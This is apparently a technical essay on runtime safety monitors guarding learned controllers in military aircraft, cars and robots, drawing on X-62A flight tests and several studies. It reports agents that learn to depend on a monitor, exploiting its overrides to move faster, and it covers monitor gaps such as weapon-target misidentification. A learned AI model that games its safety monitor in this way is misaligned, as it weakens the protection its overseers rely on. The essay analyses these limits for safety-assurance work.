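The later network was safer than the earlier one without the monitor but more dangerous with it. It had learned to avoid many of the situations that the monitor handled well, and a larger share of its remaining mistakes were ones the monitor could not correct. Applying the monitor's old success rate to the fifth network would have given a prediction of 0.107 crashes per km over all traffic conditions, but the actual figure was 0.174.

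The car was far from roadworthy, since even with the monitor it crashed every few kilometres. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect exists and make no claim about how common it is. Their monitor also lacked a safety envelope backed by a proof. It missed between 24% and 46% of potential crashes, so the controller could still have a large influence on the result.

Retraining the network affects a monitor with such a proof less, because the proof still holds. The monitor's remaining failures happen when one of the proof's assumptions is false, for example because a pull-up is weaker than expected at high speed or a sensor misreads at steep bank angles. How often the aircraft gets into those conditions depends on the controller, so a programme that retrains its controller has to measure the demand rate again and check whether it has tested the monitor in the conditions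 where the new demands occur. Terrosi and colleagues would go further and reassess the whole system at every change.

### Training with a monitor in the loop

How often the monitor has to intervene also depends on how the controller was trained. Developers can run the monitor during training to expose the controller to the overrides it will meet in service, but the controller may then learn to rely on them.

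*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) is the most systematic test of whether agents become dependent on the monitor. The team trained 880 agents, ten for each of 88 combinations of task, learning algorithm, type of monitor and training method. The tasks were to balance a pendulum and dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The spacecraft started 100 to 150 metres from its target and had to arrive at less than 0.2 metres per second, under a speed limit that tightened as it got closer. After training, the team tested each agent 100 times with the monitor on and 100 times with it off. An agent that did much worse without the monitor had become dependent on it.

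Whether this happened varied, even between agents that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The clearest cases came from two-dimensional docking with a switching monitor that simulated its backup manoeuvre in every cycle. These are the averages for agents trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm:

| Training method | Docked with monitor on | Docked with monitor off | Steps overridden per attempt |
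|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor, penalty for speeding | 91% | 93% | 0.6 |
| No monitor, no penalty | 73% | 27% | 191 |
| Monitor, no penalty | 92% | 34% | 137 |
| Monitor, penalty for overrides | 73% | 46% | 108 |
| Monitor, agent learns from corrected commands | 2% | 0% | 456 |

With the monitor on, agents trained with a monitor and no penalty docked as reliably as those that had learned the speed limit through penalties. A test that recorded only success and safety would have shown no difference between the two groups, but the monitor overrode the first group about 225 times as often. By the demand-rate calculation, if the monitor had a small chance of failure, the first group would break far more limits than the second. The ratio is only a rough guide, because a long override is counted once for every step it lasts.

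Hamilton and colleagues conclude that an agent can become dependent on a monitor only if it trains with one, but their results suggest a broader cause. Agents trained with neither a monitor nor a penalty also did much worse when the monitor was off, since nothing in their training had discouraged speeding. The results were also noisy, as four batches trained this way with the same described set-up docked without a monitor in 20% to 47% of attempts, according to the appendix.

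Relying on the monitor also saved time, because the agents could approach as fast as it allowed and let it brake for them. Attempts by the agents trained with a monitor and no penalty were about a third shorter than attempts by the agents that had learned the speed limit. A dogfighting agent might similarly rely on a monitor to keep it above an altitude floor if flying low helps it win.

Penalising overrides prevented dependence on the monitor in some settings but not in others. It worked in three-dimensional docking with the same type of monitor, where the trained agents almost never needed an override. The penalty may have been too weak in the two-dimensional case. It was 0.001 per step, so 108 overridden steps cancelled about a tenth of the reward for docking. The team left the effect of larger penalties to later work.

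The worst results in the table came from agents that learned only from the monitor's corrected commands. Similarly, in the pendulum experiment by Phan and colleagues, networks trained on replacement commands kept issuing dangerous ones. However, the same method worked well on Hamilton and colleagues' pendulum with a different learning algorithm.

Hamilton and colleagues recommend training without a monitor and penalising the agent for breaking safety limits. If training has to be safe, as it does on a real machine, they recommend using a monitor and penalising the agent when the monitor overrides it. Most military programmes could choose the first option, because a crash in a simulator does no damage.

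The study also shows why a programme must distinguish overrides from demands. In tests of penalty-trained docking agents, a filter that trims commands early altered about 135 steps per attempt. With the filter off, the same agents broke a limit on only about one step per attempt. Almost all of the alterations were unnecessary for safety, so counting them as demands would make a good controller look dangerous.

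### Results from 2025 and 2026

The 2022 study used small networks and simple tasks and included no tests on a real vehicle. Later work has examined when training with a monitor is harmless.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training with a safety filter need not reduce a controller's final performance. The theorem assumes a perfect filter, which blocks every command that would make a future failure unavoidable and passes all others. The filter becomes part of the environment in which the controller learns. A controller that is optimal in this environment performs as well as the best possible safe controller, as long as the same filter stays in place after training.

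The theorem does not limit the demand rate. The agent's reward depends only on the command the vehicle carries out after filtering, so two controllers that lead to the same executed commands earn the same reward, even if the filter overrides one at every step and never the other. This difference in how often the filter intervenes is irrelevant if the filter is perfect, but it determines the accident rate if the filter fails on 1 demand in 10,000.

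In Oh and colleagues' experiments with a simulated car, a filter that simulated an escape at every step allowed no violations during training. A filter that relied on a neural network's estimate of safety allowed some, though fewer than unfiltered training did. Controllers trained with either filter performed at least as well as those trained without one.

Some agents do learn to need fewer overrides. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), the filter corrected a drifting car's planner heavily early in training and much less later. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) reports that agents in a competitive game learned tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides, and calls it critical to use the same filter in training and in service. One explanation that fits these results and the docking experiments is that agents avoid overrides that reduce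 their reward and rely on those that help.

Other agents depend on the monitor at most steps. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trains controllers that choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one. In a variant with a fixed waiting time, the monitor overrode the pendulum controller on 80.6% of steps, and the system behaved like a conventional controller. Removing the monitor and its penalty from the full method doubled a measure of how far the system strayed from its target for a pole balanced on a cart, and tripled it for a quadrotor.

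Leaving the monitor out of training has a drawback too. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) studies robots that learn from demonstrations and get a safety filter only after training. The filter's corrections can push the robot into states that no demonstration covered, where its commands become unreliable and it fails its task. An aircraft could have the same problem after its first override. If its controller then behaved erratically near the altitude floor, one demand would quickly lead to several more. Developers who train without a monitor therefore need to measure the demand rate with the monitor switched on, over flights long enough to show how the controller behaves after an override.

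## Hazards and mission performance that the envelope does not cover

Even a monitor that never fails protects only against the hazards that engineers have written into it. The argument's third premise is that they can write every hazard that matters as a safety limit the monitor can check. That is easy for an altitude floor, a number the monitor can compare with an altimeter reading, but there is no such number for shooting at the wrong aircraft.

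### Hazards with and without a boundary

A monitor can enforce a limit only if its sensors show how close the vehicle is to breaking it and a backup can stop that from happening. Hazards differ widely on both counts:

| Hazard | What the monitor must sense | Is that sensing learned? | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting the ground | Own height and speed, terrain map | No | Pull up |
| Leaving the permitted airspace | Own position | No | Turn back |
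| Overloading the airframe | Load factor | No | Ease the pull |
| Colliding with a friendly aircraft | Position that the other aircraft transmits | No | Turn away |
| Colliding with an opponent | Opponent's position and possible manoeuvres | Often | Turn away, perhaps into its fire |
| Attacking a misidentified target | What the object is | Usually | Hold fire |
| Engaging a target nobody intended | What the object is and whether orders cover it | Partly | Hold fire |
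| Flying safely but failing the mission | Mission plan and progress | Not if the plan is machine-readable | Depends on the mission |

A monitor can easily prevent some unintended engagements by blocking weapon release outside a given area or time window, or without a permission signal. It is much harder to check whether a vehicle inside the area is the one the commander had in mind. Whether a release is acceptable can also change while the aircraft's own state stays the same. *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (Gautham et al., 2022) gives the example of braking, which may prevent a collision on a dry road but come too late on snow. Similarly, a weapon release that was acceptable a minute ago may be wrong once friendly troops have moved in.

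Recognising a target usually takes a neural network. If the monitor relies on the same network as the learned controller, the same mistake affects both. A separate network would help, but it is also learned, so the programme has to show how often it errs in the conditions where the aircraft will fight. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from an advocacy group, warns that a targeting algorithm trained in one environment will give confident but wrong outputs in another. It adds that neither operators nor current systems can be relied on to notice these errors in real time.

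*Certified Control* (2021) describes the underlying difficulty for self-driving cars. A monitor should be verifiable, tolerant (intervening only when necessary) and sensitive (keeping the vehicle safe across a wide range of typical conditions). But a monitor that is both tolerant and sensitive needs sophisticated perception, which is too complex to verify.

Designers face the same choice in target identification. A monitor that blocks fire only at aircraft transmitting a friendly signal is simple to verify and rarely blocks a legitimate shot, but it does not protect a friendly aircraft whose transmitter has failed. Requiring positive identification from two independent sensors would protect that aircraft but also block many legitimate shots. An image-recognition network might do better on both counts, but engineers could not prove it correct.

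They can still measure how much such a monitor helps. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) evaluates a learned monitor that looks for perception errors, scoring it by how much safety it adds, how much hazard remains and how much it reduces availability. This evidence can support a claim that misidentification is rarer with the monitor, but not that the system is safe whatever the learned controller does. The altitude floor was independent of the training simulator because that stronger claim held for it.

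### Why a monitor cannot guarantee a mission

Even with better sensors, a runtime monitor could not enforce a mission goal such as "eventually find the target." *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) cites a classical result in computer science that a monitor watching a program run can enforce only safety properties. In this technical sense, a safety property is a rule that something bad never happens, so any violation occurs at a definite moment. For example, "never descend below 1,000 feet" is a safety property, and a monitor can block the command that would break it. The search goal is not a safety property, because the aircraft might still find the target however long it has searched, so there is no moment at which the monitor must step in.

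A deadline turns the goal into a rule that the aircraft can break. If the aircraft must reach the target within 20 minutes, a monitor could reject any command that would make this impossible. But it could guarantee arrival only if the backup controller could finish the journey in time from every state the monitor allows. A verified backup that could complete the whole mission would remove much of the reason for using a learned controller.

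Safety limits and goals also differ in whether a best switching rule exists, as Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) found in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*. In their mathematical setting, if at least one switching rule always keeps a vehicle within its safety limits, then one of those safe rules earns the most reward. When the vehicle must reach a goal, there may be no best rule. In their example, the untrusted controller shuttles between a starting point and a place that earns a reward, while the backup goes to the goal. For any rule that eventually takes the vehicle to the goal, another earns slightly more by allowing one more round trip first, so no rule is best.

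### Hazard analysis of a neural-network wingman

The wingman study by Hobbs and colleagues gives the most detailed list of what a monitor around a neural network does not cover. It examines the proposed flight test in which a filtered network joins a crewed lead aircraft in formation.

Systems-theoretic process analysis is a method for finding dangerous interactions as well as broken components. Analysts begin with the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of every controller, human or automatic, and the signals it sends. For each signal, they ask whether it could be unsafe to send it, not send it, send it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or too late. Each "yes" is an unsafe control action, for which they describe possible causes and write requirements.

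The team counts failure to achieve the mission's goals as a loss alongside death, damage and entry into prohibited airspace, partly because a failed test means another flight, which exposes the pilots to risk again. The filter directly addresses two of the six hazards on the team's list: coming too close to another aircraft and leaving the permitted airspace. The aircraft's safety trips and its pilot help guard against loss of control and excessively aggressive manoeuvres. The remaining two, losing the recorded data and failing to carry out the planned operations, concern only the mission.

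For the network, the unsafe control actions include commanding a collision course, sending no command because of a fault, and sending a command at the wrong time. The protection produces a longer list:

| Unsafe action by the protection | Possible cause | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Filter sends a wrong command | Faulty position report, wrongly entered geofence, or speed in feet per second where the receiver expects knots | Collision or departure from the airspace |
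| Filter steers through the lead's jet wash | Filter has no model of jet wash | Loss of control |
| Filter commands a manoeuvre beyond the safety trips | Aircraft is outside the filter's design range | Early end to the test, or harm to pilot or aircraft |
| Filter responds late | Calculation overruns its time slot, or clocks drift apart | Collision or departure from the airspace |
| Filter sends no command | Lost data, no safe command available, or filter switched on after a limit is already broken | Collision or departure from the airspace |
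| Safety trip acts too early | Sensor noise near a limit | Lost test data |

The team's tables contain no case in which the filter overrides the network for too long, although the method covers duration. In one such case, a filter would keep the wingman away from its leader after the danger had passed. This would prevent the wingman from joining the formation, which is a failure to carry out planned operations. The team describes its requirements as early work and leaves acceptable rates of missed dangers and false alarms to be set during design.

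Jet wash is also an example of a measurable hazard that fits poorly into an envelope. Flying through it quickly may be harmless, but staying in it can cause excessive wear or loss of control. The team therefore made avoiding it a "soft" constraint, which is desirable but not strictly enforced. For training, the team defined a zone of 50 feet around the lead's path over the previous 60 seconds. Another soft constraint is for the wingman to stay at or below the lead's altitude when they are within 500 feet of each other, so that the safety pilot can see the lead. The network learns these constraints through penalties in training, and the safety pilot decides when a violation requires action. On an uncrewed aircraft, compliance would depend mainly on the training, and therefore on the simulator.

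The analysis assumes that the lead flies a planned manoeuvre and that no adversary is present. It therefore leaves out the hazards of hostile aircraft and mistaken attack, which an analysis of a combat mission would need to include.

### When no manoeuvre is safe

A backup manoeuvre that ends in a steady circle is safe in clear airspace, but it makes the aircraft an easy target for an opponent behind it. The pull-up in the earlier example also keeps the aircraft on a predictable path for almost four seconds. The pull-up is still right if the alternative is hitting the ground. It may be wrong if the limit is a minimum altitude set for training or a separation distance with room to spare, because breaking such a limit may be worth it to survive, even though nobody should break it on a test range.

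Designers could try to include the opponent in the envelope. *Turning Safety into Competence*, a study of robots in competitive games, does this by allowing only actions that keep the robot recoverable whatever its opponent does next. In air combat, the set of recoverable states might be very small, and an aircraft that an opponent has already outmanoeuvred might be outside it, where the proof does not apply.

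The monitor would then detect the danger correctly but could do nothing about it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that detection is ineffective if the response comes too late for safe intervention. It recommends specifying a response and a deadline for each monitored condition. In the wingman test, the filter would alert the safety pilot if it could find no safe command. An uncrewed fighter would have to continue with the least bad option, and choosing that option is the kind of tactical decision that developers train the learned controller to make.

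Holding fire is a simple backup that prevents a mistaken attack when the autonomy misidentifies a target, but the monitor can't reliably tell when to use it. Holding fire may also leave the aircraft, or the people it is defending, exposed to a real attacker.

### A driving study with mission failures

A vehicle can fail its mission without coming near a safety limit. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether ordinary vehicle-level protection would help in such cases. In their highway simulator, a car had to pass certain checkpoints, avoid restricted regions and reach its goal within a fuel budget. The faults they injected into the planner's commands made the car skip a checkpoint, enter a restricted region or lose so much time that it could no longer finish.

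They tried six arrangements, each in 108 simulated missions with the same faults and traffic conditions. These are four of them:

| Protection | Mission success | Detection of mission failures ahead | Restricted-region violations | Fallbacks per mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 31% | 0 |
| Simplex monitor for vehicle safety | 44% | 0% | 31% | 1.4 |
| Mission rules checked in the current state | 44% | 41% | 29% | 30.3 |
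| Vehicle and mission rules checked in predicted states | 73% | 59% | 15% | 5.4 |

The simplex monitor intervened against local dangers but made no difference to mission success. Checking the mission rules only in the current state did not help either, because the monitor often reacted after the mission could no longer succeed. Predicting several steps ahead raised the success rate by 29 percentage points, much more than the uncertainty of about 9 points on each success rate.

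The team repeated the test on a smaller scale with a neural network choosing the commands. Over 36 missions, the network succeeded 28% of the time on its own, 25% with vehicle-level protection and 75% with the mission-level monitor.

The simplex monitor had no information about checkpoints, restricted regions or fuel, so its zero detection rate is unsurprising. Part of the improvement came from what amounts to a geofence, which a vehicle-level monitor could have included. The study still clearly shows that a programme cannot infer mission success from vehicle-level protection. It also shows that a monitor can enforce some mission rules when engineers can specify the whole mission as locations and a fuel budget.

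Even with the best monitor, 30 missions failed. The fallback activated in all of them, but it could only slow the car and follow a lane, which was often not enough to rescue the mission in dense traffic. Vehicle safety failed in 24 of the 30, so this protection was much weaker than a proven safety envelope. In missions without faults, the monitor rejected 8% of feasible commands when it predicted four steps ahead and 1% when it predicted one, but with one step it rescued far fewer of the faulty missions.

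### What overrides cost in performance

Claims about effectiveness, such as a win rate, still need evidence from real fights or a credible simulation of them. The simulation must include the monitor, because the monitor may prevent the controller from winning fights it would otherwise win.

*Turning Safety into Competence* measured this effect in a simulated game between two four-legged robots, an attacker that had to reach a line and a defender that had to stop it. A robot lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. The team trained agents with four standard methods for safe reinforcement learning, then added a learned safety filter to the finished agents. A fifth group trained with the filter from the start. Each result comes from 31,200 games:

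| How the agents learned safety | Wins without filter | Wins with filter | Safe games without filter | Safe games with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game ends at a violation | 68% | 46% | 70% | 69% |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 51% | 42% | 69% | 77% |
| Limit on expected violations | 22% | 31% | 47% | 71% |
| Adjustable penalty | 63% | 50% | 68% | 76% |
| Filter present throughout training | – | 78% | – | 88% |

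Adding the filter reduced the win rate for three of the four standard methods, even though it usually prevented some of the violations that lose a game. According to the team, these agents kept proposing unsafe actions in some states, and the repeated overrides disrupted their play. Testing the first group without the filter would have overestimated its win rate, which was 68% without the filter and 46% with it. In a second, symmetrical version of the game, the filter improved safety for all four methods and changed their win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points.

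A robot can also be safe without being any good at its task. In tests against a human, one of the unfiltered robots was safe in all ten of its games as defender but won none. It wandered across the field without challenging the attacker.

A rough calculation shows how much frequent overrides could reduce an aircraft's performance. Suppose a gun shot requires three uninterrupted seconds of aiming and overrides occur at random, on average once every m seconds. The chance of three clear seconds is then e^(−3/m), which is 95% with one override a minute, 74% with one every ten seconds and 37% with one every three seconds. Real overrides would cluster near the limits, so an opponent could reduce the aircraft's chances further by drawing the fight down to the altitude floor. To predict this, the simulator has to model the opponent's tactics as well as the monitor.

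Caution can reduce mission performance even without an opponent. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) studies drones that must keep apart when satellite navigation is unreliable. Its filter gives the learned controller a worst-case picture of nearby traffic, which makes the drones slow down earlier and more often than the real situation may require. This can lengthen flights and reduce how many drones the airspace can handle, but the study leaves measuring these effects to later work.

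Defenders of runtime assurance reply that good design can avoid most of the loss in performance. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, attribute this loss to the separation between controller and filter. In their simulations and tests on a small drone, controllers that trained with the filter learned to account for it and performed better. Oh and colleagues go further, calling it a misconception that enforcing safety must limit performance, but their proof assumes a perfect filter. A real filter with margins for wind, delay and sensor error blocks some safe commands, so the controller loses any performance it could have gained from them.

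*Turning Safety into Competence* proves a similar result for contests. With perfect filters, an opponent that also restricts itself to safe actions cannot exploit the best filtered strategies. An enemy might take unsafe actions, however, particularly if its aircraft is expendable. In the symmetrical simulated game, the filtered agents still performed well against opponents without filters. The most successful opponent's win rate against them was only 11 percentage points higher than theirs.

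### How long the learned controller stays in charge

Research on optimal switching measures part of this loss of mission performance by utilisation, the share of time the untrusted controller is in charge. Miller and colleagues show with a small example why a safety envelope can make this share needlessly low. An untrusted controller moves a vehicle from one state to a second and back. Both states are safe, but the backup controller would cause an accident if it took over in the second. An envelope monitor therefore never lets the untrusted controller act, although using it all the time would be safe.

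Miller and colleagues instead trained the switching rule by reinforcement learning. The rule earned a reward for each step on which it used the untrusted controller and a penalty for entering an unsafe state. For a system with n states, a maximum reward of r per step and a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less, the penalty is

−r / (γⁿ(1 − γ))

The team replaced n with the maximum number of steps in a run. With its values of 400 steps, γ = 0.995 and r = 1, the penalty is about 1,500. Even when discounted to the end of a run, the penalty cancels the 200 points that a rule could earn by using the untrusted controller forever, so an optimal rule will avoid every unsafe state if it can.

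The team compared this rule with one that computes which states the vehicle could reach under the untrusted controller. In each scenario, one or more followers had to stay near a leader without hitting it:

| Scenario | Utilisation with learned rule | Utilisation with computed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 65% | 20% |
| Vehicles turning in a plane | 57% | 7% |
| The same with an obstacle | 53% | 78% |
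| Aircraft among obstacles | 89% | 48% |
| Four followers with an obstacle | 47% | 54% |

The computed rule used a true safety envelope only in cruise control, because the team could not easily calculate one for the other scenarios. In cruise control, the learned rule more than tripled the share of time that the untrusted controller ran.

It did so by giving up some of the independence that made the monitor attractive. The learned rule can allow states from which the backup could not recover, if the untrusted controller got out of them safely in training. If developers retrain that controller, its behaviour may change and the rule may no longer be safe. The rule also depends on the simulator it was trained in. Neither rule allowed a safety limit to be broken in 100 random runs of each scenario, but by the statistical rule of three this shows only that the failure rate is probably below about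 3%.

Utilisation is also an imperfect measure of mission performance. When the team rewarded the cruise-control rule for keeping the follower in the right place, the rule used the untrusted controller only 5.6% of the time, and the follower stayed slightly closer to the leader on average. The backup controller could do that job well, but it probably could not do well in a dogfight, where low utilisation would be a warning sign. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* likewise treats frequent filter activation as a possible sign that safety margins are shrinking, even if no single override is a failure.

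### Adding monitors for mission rules

Engineers can add monitors to address gaps in the envelope. *Supervised Autonomous Function Executive*, a presentation by the vendor MTSI, describes simple, deterministic software that uses several monitors to keep a vehicle from violating criteria its user has selected. Those criteria could include mission rules, such as where the aircraft may not release weapons or how much fuel it must keep for the return flight. The driving study suggests that such rules can help if the monitor looks far enough ahead.

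A runtime assurance system can have several monitors and still not protect the mission. Shield AI (2025) describes a multi-monitor system for aircraft ranging from small drones to large uncrewed combat aircraft. Its stated purpose is to prevent commands that endanger flight, such as those leading to a ground or air collision, so it would not stop a safely flown attack on the wrong target.

Some military writers want to put rules of engagement into software as well. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point discusses a proposal that commanders encode their standards for selecting targets and withdraw a weapon's authority to act when its reliability degrades. The article adds that restoring permission also needs a rule, because a system whose evidence hovers around a threshold could otherwise gain and lose permission repeatedly, much as an unlatched monitor can switch rapidly back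 and forth between controllers. The suggested remedy is hysteresis, a higher threshold for restoring permission than for withdrawing it. For example, a weapon might lose permission when confidence in the target's identity falls below 95% and regain it only after five seconds above 99%.

This would stop the switching but not make the confidence figure correct. A network that classified a civilian vehicle as a target with 99% confidence would satisfy the rule. The programme would need evidence of how often such errors occur with the weapon's sensors, in the weather and against the deception it will encounter. If the network was trained on simulated images, the credibility of that simulator would become part of the safety case, because the monitor would depend on it.

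## Tests of monitors guarding simulation-trained controllers

A direct test of the argument would take a badly trained controller, run it with and without a monitor, and record both broken safety limits and failed missions. Collins Aerospace came close to this with a taxiing aircraft. A neural network used camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline, and the steering relied on those estimates. To provoke unsafe behaviour, the team trained the network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. With the protection switched on, the monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe, as it did with a network trained on afternoon images and run at noon.

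The protection estimated the distance from the centreline in three other ways, using GPS velocity, measured accelerations, and conventional image processing that looks for the line. Software selected the estimate with the highest confidence and decided whether the aircraft should continue, slow down or halt. Only the image processing used camera images directly, but the system could use its result to correct the GPS position and to start the acceleration-based estimate. Poor light could therefore affect all three estimates.

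Collins Aerospace does not say how many runs it made or whether they were in simulation, so the demonstration shows that the method can work but not how often it does. Taxiing is also an easy case, because the aircraft can stop. The team itself asks whether engineers can always find a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the network.

### Race cars trained in simulation

Musau, Hamilton and colleagues report much fuller results in *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*. They used a one-tenth-scale race car and four learned controllers, all trained in a simulator at 1 m/s on a track without obstacles. Two imitated recorded driving, and two learned by reinforcement learning to complete laps as quickly as possible. The team then placed six traffic cones at random on the simulated track.

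Twenty times a second, the monitor calculated every position the car could reach in the next second if it kept its current command. If any of them touched a wall or a cone, a simpler controller that steered toward gaps took over. It kept control until the learned controller had proposed safe commands for 1.25 seconds.

In 1,440 simulated runs, with and without cones, the car collided with something in 93. More than half of these collisions happened at 1.5 m/s, the highest speed tested, with one of the two imitating controllers driving. The team had based the monitor's one-second look-ahead on how long the real car takes to stop. Friction in the simulator was quite different, so the monitor had to look further ahead there, and these collisions disappeared when it did.

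The real car completed 80 runs without a collision, on a track without cones and at no more than 1 m/s. But the learned controllers spent much less time in charge than they had in simulation. These are their average shares of driving time at 1 m/s:

| Learned controller | Simulated track with cones | Simulated track without cones | Real track without cones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation from camera images | 54% | 79% | 10% |
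| Imitation from laser distances | 61% | 95% | 14% |
| Reinforcement learning, neural network | 13% | 11% | 10% |
| Reinforcement learning, linear rule | 46% | 50% | 24% |

As the argument predicts, controllers that transferred poorly from the simulator spent less time driving, and the car stayed safe. However, most of the real track was less than a metre wide, while the simulated one was at least two metres wide everywhere, so the monitor would have intervened more often on the real track even if the simulator had been perfect. Since the backup drove about three-quarters of the time or more in every set-up, the absence of collisions is mostly evidence that the backup drives well.

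The backup had also not been proven safe. The monitor checked where the current command would lead but not whether the backup could still recover the car, so the car could have entered a state where a collision was unavoidable. Musau and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a verified backup to later work.

### AI dogfights on the X-62A

The X-62A flights put simulation-trained controllers in a full-size fighter. The agents in DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme learned to dogfight through billions of simulated runs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The early simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe, so an agent faced no penalty for manoeuvring harder than a real jet could withstand. The programme added those rules before the first flight.

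The aircraft had safety trips to protect it from flaws that nobody had noticed. The Air Current describes a system, first proven in the late 1990s, that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one of them, a trip disconnects the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, says that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially" and then slowly improve.

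The trips work because the X-62A's experimental systems are independent of its F-16 flight controls. In Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using to test out AI* (2023), the school's research director explains that the aircraft reverts to those controls when the experimental systems disengage. The Air Force replaced much of the aircraft's computing equipment in 2022 but did not change the trips, then flew tests to prove that the arrangement still worked with the new equipment. The pilot in the back seat could also shut off the experimental systems at any time. At the end of 2022, only three people were qualified to sit there.

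The agents first flew in December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counts 12 flights, but programme officials gave Breaking Defense figures that total about 14. DARPA's agents practised dogfighting and AFRL's agents fought at longer range, all against simulated opponents. Both programmes kept the aircraft inside real airspace boundaries.

Engineers could replace one agent with another in minutes. They could update an agent using data from a flight and fly it again within hours, without airworthiness or safety problems. An official quoted by AFRL calls the design of the trip system key to this speed. The trips stayed the same when the agents changed, so the team did not have to establish the aircraft's safety again for each new agent. Gray told The Air Current that every test had been "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

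In September 2023 the agents began dogfighting F-16s flown by human pilots. Aerospace America reports that engineers often changed the software overnight and uploaded it while the X-62A was taxiing or already in the air. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights, or almost 5,000 per flight. Air & Space Forces Magazine instead places the 21 flights before the dogfights.

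The programme increased the danger gradually. The X-62A first flew defensively against the crewed F-16s, then offensively, and finally nose to nose. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots never had to disconnect an agent during the dogfights.

### Separating the trips from the other protection

Kohler reports that the pilots never used their switch but does not give the number of trips. The pilots' record alone does not show that the agents were safe, because a trip could have disconnected an agent before the pilot needed to. If there were also no trips, the agents rarely or never approached a limit, which would be evidence about the agents and their simulator. Many trips would mean that the agents often needed protection and that the trips provided it, so the record would be evidence about the trips instead.

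The trips also had help that a combat aircraft without a crew would not have:

| Protection | Contribution on the X-62A | Combat aircraft without a crew |
|---|---|---|
| Safety trips | Disconnected the agent near a limit | Possible, but an automatic backup must replace the pilot |
| Safety pilot | Took over after a trip and watched for problems that no limit covered | Absent |
| Test range and rules | Familiar airspace, a 10,000-foot altitude floor and 1,000 feet of separation | Enemy aircraft, and perhaps a need to fly low |
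| Gradual build-up | Revealed errors in easier situations first | Finished before the aircraft enters service |

The pilots noticed that Shield AI's agent was closing too aggressively. That is a matter of judgement, and it may not break a limit until the aircraft are dangerously close.

A pilot could do little about a sudden error in a nose-to-nose pass. If 1,200 miles per hour was the aircraft's closing speed, a 2,000-foot gap between them would have disappeared in just over a second. Safety at that point depended mainly on how the test was set up, the agent's earlier record in easier encounters, and the other pilot.

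The X-62A may also have narrowed the gap between simulator and aircraft. According to Breaking Defense, it flies as a simulated F-16 even in tests of an F-16, so that the quirks of the individual jet do not affect the results. If the agents trained on a similar model, they were controlling a real aircraft that imitated their simulator, which an ordinary fighter would not do.

The trips rely on a human as the final backup, so they are not a simplex monitor with a proven safety envelope. The Guardrails filter has a proof and flew on the same aircraft in 2024, but a human gave the commands. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* placed a filter around a controller trained by reinforcement learning, using a model of the X-62A built from flight data. The filter kept the aircraft within its limits, but this was shown only in simulation.

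### Missile evasion and live sensor data

Have Remy, an Air Force-funded project in 2025, tested on the X-62A whether agents trained in simplified simulators could cope with real flight. Lockheed Martin created dozens of missile-evasion agents and randomly varied the simulated conditions during training. A flight test engineer told Aerospace America that this variation was meant to cover the real aircraft's behaviour. The best agents moved on to more realistic simulators, and at least five reached the final stage of about six live flights. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points.

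Each run ended and the crew took over when the agent dodged the simulated missile, the missile hit, or the aircraft exceeded its safety parameters. Most of the manoeuvres were what the crews expected from the simulator, and the participants agreed that the agents had made the transition to real flight. However, one agent banked right and pushed the nose down to turn left, and the crew floated out of their seats. A monitor would let a manoeuvre this strange pass if it broke no limit.

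Have Remy's participants stressed that they were not testing whether the agents avoided every missile, and escape was impossible in some scenarios. The project is therefore good evidence that agents trained in simple simulators can fly a real jet under supervision, but weak evidence that they would survive a real attack.

Search noted in 2025 that the X-62A did not yet use real sensors or face uncooperative opponents. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports eight later flights in which an agent used data from an infrared sensor on the X-62A to carry out 27 intercepts of a live T-38 jet. This removes Search's first objection, but only for one sensor and one kind of task. Lockheed Martin does not say how the aircraft was protected or whether the T-38 tried to escape.

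### The F-16's ground collision record

The record of Auto GCAS, the F-16's ground collision avoidance system, comes from everyday service rather than tests. Fabara (2012) reports that between 1992 and 2004, the US Air Force had 34 accidents in which pilots flew F-16s into the ground, killing 24 people. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives totals of 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Popular Science reports that two of the pilots had lost consciousness over Nevada within six months of each other.

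These rescues are the best evidence that a monitor's plant model can be accurate enough in service. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the designers made the system wait until the pilot has only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds left to react. An aircraft descending at 100 m/s loses 25 to 80 metres in that time, so the system has to predict its own pull-up well.

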